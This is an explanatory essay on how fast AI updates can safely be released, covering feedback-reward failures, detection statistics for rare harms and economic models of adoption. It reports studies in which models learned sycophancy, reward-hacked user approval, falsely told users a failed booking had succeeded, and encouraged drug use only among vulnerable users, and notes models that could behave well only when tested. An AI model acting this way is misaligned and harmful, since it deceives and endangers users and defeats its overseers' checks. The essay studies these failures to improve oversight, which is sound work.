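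OpenAI afterwards changed its release rules so that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, can block a launch even when the ratings look good. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain versions early, and announce even subtle updates. None of these changes sets a minimum time before release.

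Speed did help with the repair. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the rollback was complete five days after the release began. If OpenAI had waited until the next regular update to fix the problem, users might have had the sycophantic version for ten weeks.

### What people reward

Meta has run something close to a controlled test of this problem on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight training gave to "Love" reactions, the heart emoji people can leave on replies from Meta's chatbot. They trained a second model on a million stored examples to predict which replies would get a heart and used its predictions as a reward, so the feedback loop was not fast. They then tested all three versions on the public, with at least a million prompts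 for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so stored replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The model trained with the greatest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. In one case, a user typed gibberish several times and got a warm farewell each time. Users also tend not to give hearts to refusals, so the reward sometimes penalized correct refusals. Meta relied on a separate safety reward to offset this.

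The researchers trained all three versions the same way, and the fault grew with the weight on hearts. This is good evidence that the signal, rather than the speed of feedback, caused the fault. The harm was mild, and the version with a small weight on hearts showed no repetitive goodbyes. A developer can apparently use a flawed signal safely if it doesn't weight the signal too heavily and measures other things as well.

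Flattery is a more serious problem than misplaced goodbyes because people like it. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment, published by Stanford researchers in *Science* in March 2026, in which people discussed a personal conflict with an AI. Those whose AI flattered them became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. A company that watched only ratings and return visits would conclude that the flattering model was the better product.

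The same researchers gave 11 models from several companies real requests for advice. On average, the models endorsed the user's behaviour about 88% of the time, compared with 39% for people who answered the same requests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains how training can produce this. The reward model, which is trained to predict people's ratings, learns that they prefer answers that agree with them, and the chatbot then learns to give such answers. More capable models can be worse because they are better at inferring what the user already believes.

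Time alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that another Stanford team followed known weaknesses of language models over several years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but sycophancy had got worse.

Sales and votes can be bad rewards too. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

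### Harm aimed at a few people

The most worrying experiments involve users who reward a model for harming them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

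In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users tended to rate the conversation badly when they heard about the error, and they couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Some gave good ratings when the model encouraged the habit, and it learned to do so. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining.

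The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the drug-use setting vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% proper advice. The result held even when the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible. On a service with 500 million users, 2% would be 10 million people.

Ordinary precautions worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to change the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard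 tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

A slower release alone would not have exposed this harm. The vulnerable users rated the harmful version higher, and everyone else got good advice, so even a long trial based on ratings would have made the new model look better. The developer would have had to read conversations with vulnerable users or find out what happened to them later.

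The experiment has major limitations. The users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately gave some of them preferences that rewarded harm. They also kept training until ratings stopped rising, while a careful company might have stopped sooner. The study shows that a model can learn to single out a small group for harm, but it does not estimate how often this happens in real products.

### Asking people later

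If quick approval is the problem, a developer could ask for ratings after people have seen the results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant, using a language model to supply the ratings in training. The researchers trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation. For the other, they first showed the rating model what happened next, such as whether the purchased television had the resolution the buyer needed. They then tested both versions with 200 people.

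Right after the conversation, people rated the two assistants about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After learning whether their purchase met their needs, they gave the assistant trained on immediate ratings 2.65 and the other 3.71. The regret rates were 64% and 23%, respectively. Training an assistant on immediate ratings had rewarded that assistant for making products sound better than they were.

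This experiment separates the choice of signal from the speed of release better than any of the real incidents. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcome instead of waiting weeks for someone to receive a television. The simulation didn't have to be perfect, because the assistant couldn't improve a simulated result by describing the product more favourably. A developer that can simulate outcomes well could therefore keep a fast cycle and still use a better reward.

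Shopping is an easy case, though, because anyone can check a television's resolution. It is much harder to simulate whether a person will still be glad in six months that a chatbot encouraged them to leave their job. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for complicated chains of events. In those cases, the developer may have to wait for the real outcome.

### Grok's sixteen hours

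Grok's failure in July 2025 came from a change to its prompt, not from retraining. On 7 July, xAI updated the software around the model, which added a set of old instructions to the prompt. Three of these instructions caused most of the harm, according to the company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. Grok then echoed extremist posts on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

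Staff saw the replies on the morning of 8 July. At 3:13 that afternoon, xAI switched Grok off on X, according to a fuller copy of the statement in *Groks instructies*. The company then deleted the instructions and replayed the posts that had triggered the replies to check the fix. In a letter to lawmakers obtained by Jewish Insider, xAI said that the update didn't change the model's weights or training data, and that the old instructions had made the bot put engagement ahead of responsible behaviour. A developer can therefore also give a model a bad goal through written instructions.

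This incident is the strongest argument for slowing release. xAI says it normally tests changes to Grok's prompt before they go live, but those tests either missed the problem or didn't cover this update. A one-day trial on a small share of users would probably have caught the fault, since staff noticed it by the next morning. The incident supports a staged rollout of about a day, but not a 60-day wait.

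The company would also have to enforce a rule internally. After the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May, xAI promised checks to stop anyone changing the prompt without review, according to questions to the company published by Senator Hickenlooper's office. The July update went wrong less than two months later.

xAI called the update unintended, but some of the change in Grok's tone was deliberate. In June, Elon Musk, who owns the company, had publicly objected to one of Grok's answers about political violence and said xAI was working on it. By 6 July the company had completely rewritten Grok's published prompts, The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports. One new line said that Grok shouldn't avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It is hard to tell how much the planned rewrite contributed to what happened two days later.

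Quick changes also helped limit the damage. A newer version, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" that had come from the earlier failure. According to Willison (2025), xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok to rely on its own analysis.

### Where speed matters

A fast cycle completes more rounds of training before a slow check produces results. Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour after only a few rounds. Five rounds would take about a day on Cursor's cycle and nearly a year at the pace of GPT-4o's major updates. This comparison is rough, because a single retraining can contain many rounds if the developer trains on simulated users. But a company that updates several times a day can't rely on a quarterly audit to catch a bad reward.

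Speed also limits which rewards a developer can use. A developer on a five-hour cycle trains the model on what people do within a few hours. If Cursor wanted to reward only code that still worked after 30 days, it could keep releasing every five hours, but each batch of feedback would describe a version 144 releases old. By Jackson and colleagues' argument, feedback that old makes it easier to push a behaviour too far. To train on 30-day outcomes from its current model, Cursor would have to slow down to about one version a month.

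Developers can avoid most of that delay by using the slow outcomes to check the quick ones. Cursor could keep training on immediate reactions while leaving a small group of programmers on one version for a month. If those programmers kept more of its edits on the first day but had to repair more of them by the thirtieth, the company would know that its reward was wrong. It could then stop training on that reward until it fixed the problem. The same check would be slower and more intrusive for a chatbot that gives personal advice, because the developer would have to ask people how their lives had gone.

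## How long does it take to detect a harm?

A month-long check on Cursor's code would work only if enough programmers took part and the faults showed up within the month. Every rule that sets a waiting period similarly depends on how rare the harm is, how many people use the system, and how long it takes someone to report the harm. With rough figures for these, a regulator can work out how long a trial should last, which may be a few days for a widely used chatbot and several years for a hospital tool.

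### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system causes a certain harm with probability p, and the uses are independent, so one harm doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance of getting through n uses without any harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who has seen no harm can ask how large p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of such luck. The answer comes from solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

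Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n uses without harm, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three when they read about an operation with no recorded complications. The rule divides 3 by the number of cases to give an approximate upper limit on the complication rate, with 95% confidence. A surgeon who has done 60 such operations without a death can therefore rule out only death rates above 5%. For 500 acne patients in Utah, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1 in 170 for serious reactions.

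The rule also shows how large a trial needs to be. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions, a developer needs about 300,000 sessions. The sessions also have to be reasonably independent. If 3,000 people account for all 300,000 sessions, and the harm depends on something about the person, the trial has effectively tested only 3,000 cases.

The actual risk may be well below the upper limit. Suppose a hospital's old tool harmed 30 patients in 100,000 uses, or 3 in 10,000, and a new tool has harmed nobody in 5,000 uses, which gives an upper limit of 6 in 10,000. A manager who treated that limit as the new tool's actual risk would keep the old one, although the evidence slightly favours the new one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can backfire, and recommend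 combining the trial results with other knowledge of the risk.

### A worked rollout

Suppose an update to a chatbot harms someone in 1 of 100,000 sessions, and the service has 10 million sessions a day. The developer needs about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful session. If it releases the update to 1% of users, it collects 100,000 sessions a day and reaches that number in three days. A hospital tool that handles 200 cases a day would need 1,500 days, or just over four years, to reach the same number, even with every patient included.

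| System | Uses per day | Time to reach 300,000 uses | Highest rate still plausible after 14 days without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, all users | 10 million | 43 minutes | 1 in 47 million |
| Chatbot, 1% of users | 100,000 | 3 days | 1 in 470,000 |
| Hospital tool | 200 | 1,500 days | 1 in 930 |

A fixed wait of 14 days is therefore far longer than it takes to detect this harm in the chatbot and far too short to detect it in the hospital tool. Extending the wait to 60 days would lower the hospital tool's limit only to 1 in 4,000. The waits proposed for frontier models don't involve public use, so the only evidence they provide comes from the company's tests. If the company runs 20,000 test conversations without a failure, the limit is about 1 in 6,700, whether the tests take two days or sixty.

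These figures assume that the developer hears about each harm immediately. If reports instead arrive seven days late, an update that harms 100 people a day under full release will harm about 700 more people between the first case and the first report. At the 1% stage, it will harm about 7 more.

Staging limits harm mainly by keeping the number of users small while reports are delayed. Without the delay, it would make little difference to the number of people harmed. On average, the update would harm one person before the developer found out, after about 14 minutes under full release or a day at the 1% stage. If staff needed ten reports to take the problem seriously, the update would harm ten people under either plan.

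A stage should therefore last long enough for the developer to collect the necessary sessions and then receive the reports. For the chatbot, that means ten days. If the developer opened the update to everyone after three days, having collected its 300,000 sessions and seen no reports, the first report would typically arrive on about the eighth day. By then the update would have harmed around 500 people.

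The trial must also be longer if the harm sometimes happens without the update. Suppose the old version already harmed 1 session in 100,000 and the update doubles that rate. In a million sessions, the developer would expect 20 cases instead of 10. If it raised an alarm at 16 cases, it would catch the doubling about 84% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. Collecting a million sessions takes ten days at the 1% stage, before any reporting delay, and nearly 14 years at the hospital.

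Frequent updates make harm harder to detect because, strictly, each version needs its own count of sessions. If a chatbot gets a new version every day, no version gets more than 100,000 sessions at the 1% stage, so the developer can't rule out harm rates below 1 in 33,000. The developer could combine sessions from several versions, but only by assuming that none of the updates changed the risk, which is what the trial was supposed to check.

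### Looking at the data every day

A developer can often end a trial early if the harm is large, but it can't just run an ordinary statistical test every morning until something looks wrong. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once, running it separately on each day's new data for 14 days gives a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing all the data collected so far each day also raises the chance, but more slowly.

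*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix engineers kept repeating tests designed for a single use, hoping to catch faults in new software early. Repeating these tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so Netflix replaced them with sequential tests, which require stronger evidence at each check to keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit. The engineers can then check as often as they like, even after every new data point, and withdraw a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

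Netflix runs these trials as A/B tests on a small share of users, and compares the full range of results in the two groups as well as the averages. An update could leave the average time for a film to start unchanged while making it much longer for a few people with slow connections. The test calculates a band of uncertainty around each group's results and raises an alarm when the bands separate anywhere in the range. It can also end a trial once any remaining difference is too small to matter, which gives engineers a maximum length to plan for.

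The same approach could help detect harms to a small group of users, such as the vulnerable 2% in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, but only if the developer measures something that gets worse for them. Sequential tests are also still limited by the rule of three. A hospital that sees 200 patients a day will need years to rule out a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 patients, even if it checks its results every hour.

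### When to widen a release

LinkedIn turned this reasoning into a procedure for its more than 5,000 experiments a year. Its staff had been choosing their own rollout stages, and in 2015 they used over 300 different sequences. An average experiment took nearly a month to reach everyone. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) argue in *SQR* that staff often waited too long at small stages and moved too quickly once they thought they had enough users.

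A small rollout stage can cost more than a larger one. In one example, a change reduces revenue by 1%. LinkedIn would detect this in two days with 50% of users, but wouldn't detect it in two weeks with 10%. The two-week trial would also lose 40% more money, because it exposes 10% of users for 14 days instead of 50% for two.

The framework, named for speed, quality and risk, has four phases:

- In the early stages, LinkedIn moves from as little as 1% of users up to 50%, as soon as the risk looks small enough.
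- It then holds the change at 50% for at least a week. Two equal groups give the most precise comparison, and a full week includes people who visit only occasionally.
- If engineers are worried about overloading the servers, they pause briefly at a higher share, such as 75%.
- If they expect people to react differently over time, they keep a small group on the old version for a month or more.

During the early stages of a release, LinkedIn calculates risk by multiplying the size of a change's effect by the share of users it affects and the share who would receive it. It sets a minimum for both shares, so a very harmful change counts as too risky even when it reaches few people. A sequential test then compares this risk with a limit for each measure, such as revenue or visits. Each day, the system recommends widening the release, stopping it or waiting for more data.

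Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments through the system. It would have widened 58% of them after one day at the 5% stage, and a full week of data would have led to the same decision in all of those cases. The experiments it allowed to reach 50% would have taken a median of 12 days, about half the actual time. This is good evidence that many releases can safely move faster when the worst likely result is a drop in visits.

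Two of LinkedIn's settings would be dangerous in a hospital. The system allows up to a 20% chance of widening the release of a change that exceeds the limit, but only a 1% chance of stopping one that doesn't. It also recommends widening a release if the data are still inconclusive after seven days. These settings are acceptable at LinkedIn because it finds and withdraws bad changes quickly. A hospital tool would have handled only 1,400 cases in that time, so an inconclusive result would be weak evidence of safety. A stricter risk tier could reverse these settings, so that an uncertain result keeps the release small.

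### Driverless cars and very rare harms

Road deaths are so rare that even a large trial may reveal little about them. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

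Real cars will eventually be involved in deaths, which makes the task much harder. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)², where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer. If they were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles.

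Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies can't establish the safety of self-driving cars by test driving alone, and that regulators should also use simulations, pilot studies and rules that they revise as evidence arrives. Waiting until the cars have driven enough miles to establish their safety could also lead to avoidable deaths if the cars were safer than human drivers.

Driverless fleets are now much larger. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, roughly 50 million of them from April through June. At that pace, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take about 55 years.

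Large differences show up much sooner. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but Waymo doesn't give a separate comparison for deaths. Waymo also chose the method, although it publishes the data needed to repeat the analysis. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

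Even good data can reach the public late. On 24 June, Waymo (2026) published results that ran to the end of March, twelve weeks earlier. A regulator who relied on those publications could learn about a problem long after the company had replaced the software that caused it.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation also considers only how far a car has driven and ignores everything else engineers know about it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety specialists, objects that nobody would build such a car without taking extensive precautions. Safe miles then add to the confidence that those precautions already justify. This makes a shorter trial more useful, but the post accepts that strong safety claims remain hard to prove. If a company has weak evidence before the trial, a few million safe miles can't make up for it.

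### Forecasting rare failures

Developers may be able to detect harms from language models faster because they can ask a model the same question many times. Suppose a request for instructions to make a poison gas gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. A developer who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal, but asking thousands of times will show that this request is more dangerous than one that gets a harmful answer once in a million attempts.

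Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures that a small test hasn't yet produced. They estimate each test request's chance of getting a harmful answer, then use the pattern among the ten highest chances to predict the highest chance in a larger set of requests. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate the chance directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without generating thousands of replies.

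The forecast relies on a regular pattern in the logarithms of these chances. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of requests in a test each get a harmful answer at least once in a million attempts, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least once in 10,000. The natural logarithm of the chance shrinks by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold step, it reaches about −4.1 for the most dangerous 0.001%. The worst request among 100,000 would then get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, although no request in the original test came close to that rate.

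Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, mostly with Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and underestimated the danger 34% of the time. A simpler method that extrapolated from all the requests, rather than the worst ten, underestimated the danger 72% of the time.

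A factor of ten is a large error for a regulator deciding whether a product is safe enough. But a developer could use the method to decide which product needs a smaller first stage or a longer trial, without exposing users to harm. Jones and colleagues checked it only on sets of requests up to 1,000 times larger than the original test. A chatbot with 10 million sessions a day would exceed a 1,000-request test by a factor of 10,000 on its first day. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge may not be true once people adapt to the model.

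### What more users and more time don't reveal

An attacker who finds a way past a model's safeguards during a small trial has good reason to keep quiet until everyone has the model. The trial may also include no skilled attackers. If 50 of a service's users are skilled attackers and the developer picks 1% of all users at random, there is a 61% chance that it picks none of the 50. Extending the trial wouldn't help, because the same people would still be in it. The developer would do better to pay skilled testers to attack the model.

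Detection also takes longer when harms go unreported. If people report only one harm in ten, the chatbot's 1% stage needs 30 days instead of three to have a 95% chance of producing a report, plus the reporting delay. The hospital tool would need 41 years. Drug-safety specialists have long had this problem. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes multiplying the number of observed cases by up to ten to see whether a drug would still look safe if most cases went unreported. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that, under official guidance, companies should not use voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

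Multiplying the number of reports to correct for underreporting doesn't help when there are no reports, as may well be the case for applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected. Someone has to look for the harm, for example by having experienced recruiters review a random sample of rejected applicants. If they checked 3,000 and found no mistakes, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 rejections were wrong. That would be much better evidence than a year without complaints, provided the recruiters could recognise a mistake.

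The arithmetic also assumes that a system behaves the same way during the trial as it does afterwards. If a model could recognise tests and behaved well only during them, 300,000 harmless test conversations would give the developer no information about its behaviour in normal use. A trial with real users would be more informative, but it could still miss a model that misbehaved only when it had an unusual opportunity, such as access to a bank's computers. If nobody in the trial gave it that access, even ten million harmless conversations wouldn't reveal the problem.

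## Does society learn more by waiting or by deploying?

A trial reveals harm only if somebody uses the system, which seems to favour early release. But researchers can also learn about a technology before general use, and a society that adopts it too quickly may be unable to give it up. Economists who have modelled this choice give opposite advice. Their models concern how widely people adopt AI rather than how often a developer updates it, but both questions depend on whether evidence of harm emerges as time passes or as people use the system.

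### A model that favours gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors. Each uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses, which the economists call a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of them can't switch back.

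People become more confident that a technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause its disaster. A dangerous technology would therefore have a 37% chance of causing no disaster in the first 20 years. If 20 years pass without one, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls from 20% to 8.4%, and after 40 years it falls to 3.3%.

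A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected cost of being trapped. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the gain from switching now. On the right, μ is the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology causes its disaster, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The square brackets contain the loss from being trapped with the new technology. The sector loses its old output for good, and each year the new technology does damage of δ times its output, which leaves a net loss if δ is above 1. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people value the future than the present. Dividing by ρ − g converts a yearly amount that grows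 at rate g into its value today.

Suppose a sector produces $100 million a year with the old technology, growing at 2%, and would produce $130 million with the new one, growing at 2.6%. The discount rate is 4%, and a disaster would cause damage worth 1.5 times the new output. A trapped sector would lose the old output, which has a present value of $5 billion, and suffer net losses with a present value of another $4.6 billion. In the paper's example, the chance of a disaster in the first year is about 1%, and half the sectors using the technology would be trapped. The expected cost is 0.5% of $9.6 billion, or $48 million, which is more than the $30 million gain, so the sector should wait. After 20 years without a disaster, the expected cost falls to about $20 million, and the sector should switch.

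Sectors where a disaster would do less damage should switch earlier, so adoption is gradual. If damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and the two technologies start out equally good, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives the following adoption path.

| Years without a disaster | Sectors using the new technology, if it improves 2.6% a year | If it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
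| 10 | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | All | 58% |
| 60 | All | All |

The faster-improving technology starts slightly earlier but takes much longer to spread. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume a more capable technology does proportionately more damage. The other is that faster growth makes the distant future matter more. A permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount, while one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times that amount. Waiting a year still means giving up only one year's gain, so avoiding a permanent loss becomes more important than starting early.

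This result holds only if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's capability. Acemoglu and Lensman show in an online appendix that if the damage is a fixed amount, adoption should be faster when the technology improves faster. The same is true in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, though gradual adoption can still be best there. The case for slowing adoption as AI improves faster is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks, which a more capable model can make worse, than for a harm that stays the same size.

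The decades in the table also depend on pessimistic assumptions that the new technology offers no advantage at first and that annual damage in the worst sectors is five times their annual output. If the technology instead started out 50% better and improved by 2.6% a year, 12% of sectors should adopt it immediately and all of them by about year 29. The model supports caution, but it gives no basis for choosing between a 14-day wait and a 60-day one. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true values are hugely uncertain.

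Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Companies may even adopt in the wrong order, since disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for a democracy. A rule that lets low-damage sectors proceed and makes high-damage ones wait can do better than no regulation. Acemoglu and Lensman see this as support for the EU's approach of regulating AI by its intended use. It does support use-based tiers if the regulator has a reasonable idea of which uses could do the most damage.

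### What if only use reveals the harm?

In this model, society learns about the danger just as quickly if nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, but consider it reasonable because people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. The economist Joshua Gans drops this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of society that uses the technology, so society learns nothing without using it and is certain to discover any harm if everyone uses it.

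Suppose full use of an AI system brings benefits of $100 million in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it also does $350 million of damage each period. Using it for one period loses $5 million on average, so people who could learn nothing from using it would not deploy it. But suppose deploying it fully in the first period shows whether it is harmful. If it is, they stop. There is a 70% chance that it isn't, in which case they gain another $100 million in the second period. The expected value of the trial is therefore $65 million, ignoring discounting. Waiting would forgo this gain and leave people no better informed.

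The answer changes if people can't stop using the system once they adopt it. Full use would then lose an average of $5 million per period. The best first step is to adopt the system in about 47% of places, which is worth $11 million overall. The other 53% can stay out if harm appears. If the chance of harm were 20% instead of 30%, the best first step would be to adopt it in 80% of places, although someone who couldn't learn from the trial would adopt it everywhere. So when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists willing to begin.

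The two models give opposite advice because they make different assumptions about whether learning depends on use. Gans calls learning that happens without adoption "lab learning". If adoption is reversible, lab learning gives no reason to hurry or to wait, because the information arrives anyway and people can act on it later. If adoption is irreversible, lab learning can justify waiting. When people can learn only from use, reversibility strengthens the case for adopting quickly.

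Both sides leave room for limited experiments. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments instead of a pause, while damage can still be limited.

The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans thinks lab learning works well for drugs and building materials, because they behave much the same in a test as they do afterwards. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. In schools, for example, a chatbot might discourage pupils from doing their own work, but over several years it might also give them better individual teaching. A short test can't show how pupils, teachers and exams will adapt.

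Schools are also one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples of adoption that may be impossible to reverse. Neither model's simplest advice works for schools, because society learns little by waiting, and moving quickly could leave every school unable to go back. Gans's calculation for irreversible adoption suggests starting with some schools and leaving others as they are. Comparing the two groups would be most useful if they were similar and researchers followed them for years.

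### What can society reverse?

In Gans's model, adoption is reversible if people can stop using a technology, even though stopping doesn't undo the harm already done. With possible damage of $10 billion per period instead of $350 million, the trial in the example would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 2%. The model also assumes a second period in which people can use what they learned. If an AI model takes over critical computer networks, people may not get that opportunity.

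Society has abandoned some harmful technologies much more easily than others. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) contrasts leaded petrol with nuclear reactors. Governments moved drivers to unleaded petrol even though it cost more at the time. Reactors were harder to change because the US Navy's use of light-water reactors in submarines led companies to invest in that design for power stations, and other designs fell behind. Heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run and probably safer, but switching to them became expensive.

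Whether a deployment can be reversed depends partly on whether people keep a usable alternative. A hospital can switch off a faulty scan-reading program if its radiologists still read enough scans to stay in practice. If it has dismissed the radiologists, it may have to keep using the program while it hires replacements. A regulator might do more good by requiring the hospital to maintain a backup than by delaying the program by a month.

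A developer can usually withdraw a routine update to a deployed system within days, so the models give little reason to delay every such update. The case for waiting is stronger when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, or when a hospital wants to close the department an AI system would replace. This resembles the case for setting speed by the kind of change, but it depends on whether people could stop using the system, not only on whether the developer could restore its software.

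### A limited trial, then a decision

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a policy between immediate release and delay. A regulator first decides whether a product is uncertain enough to need a trial. If so, the regulator limits how many people can use it, then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw it.

In Gans's model, the chance of detecting harm rises in direct proportion to use. When adoption is reversible, the best choice is therefore always full use or none. Guerreiro and colleagues instead assume that the first testers reveal the most. In their model, a trial with n people produces useful information with probability (n/k)ᵃ, where k is the number of people needed to guarantee it and a is between 0 and 1. If a is one half and k is a million, 10,000 testers give a 10% chance and 250,000 give a 50% chance. Reaching 100% takes another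 750,000.

This assumption fits ordinary product faults better than Gans's does. On a widely used chatbot, releasing an update to 1% of users for a few days can reveal a rare fault. Releasing it to everyone would expose 100 times as many people each day for little extra information. But a small trial reveals much less about harms that appear only when most people use a product. For example, if 1% of voters try a new social media feed, researchers may learn little about what it would do to an election.

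The best size for a trial depends on the ratio of the information's future value to the expected harm from each extra tester. If a is one half, doubling this ratio quadruples the best number of testers, up to the limit of k. A developer may run a trial voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, which they describe as a way to learn about risks before wider use. But in their model, a developer ignores most of the harm to other people and tends to be too optimistic, so it releases its system more widely than is best for society.

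That optimism is also their main argument against relying on damages or taxes. Suppose society expects a product to do $100 million of harm, while its developer expects $20 million. Even if the law makes the developer pay for every injury, the developer will decide as though the bill will be $20 million. A regulator could correct this by charging a higher fee in advance, but only if it knew what the developer believed, and developers would have a reason to misreport their beliefs to lower the fee. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

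This is a serious objection to Gabriel Weil's proposal to control AI mainly through lawsuits. In the 2024 model of competing technologies, Gans also finds that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance, but everyone in that model starts with the same estimate of the danger. Where regulators and developers disagree sharply, as they do about frontier AI, Guerreiro and colleagues' assumption is more realistic.

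Their conclusion that trials with approval produce the best possible outcome is less convincing. They judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society. If the developer's estimate of $20 million were correct, the same policy could keep a useful product off the market. The trial must also give the regulator a clear enough result, which might take so long for a little-used hospital tool that its maker replaces it first.

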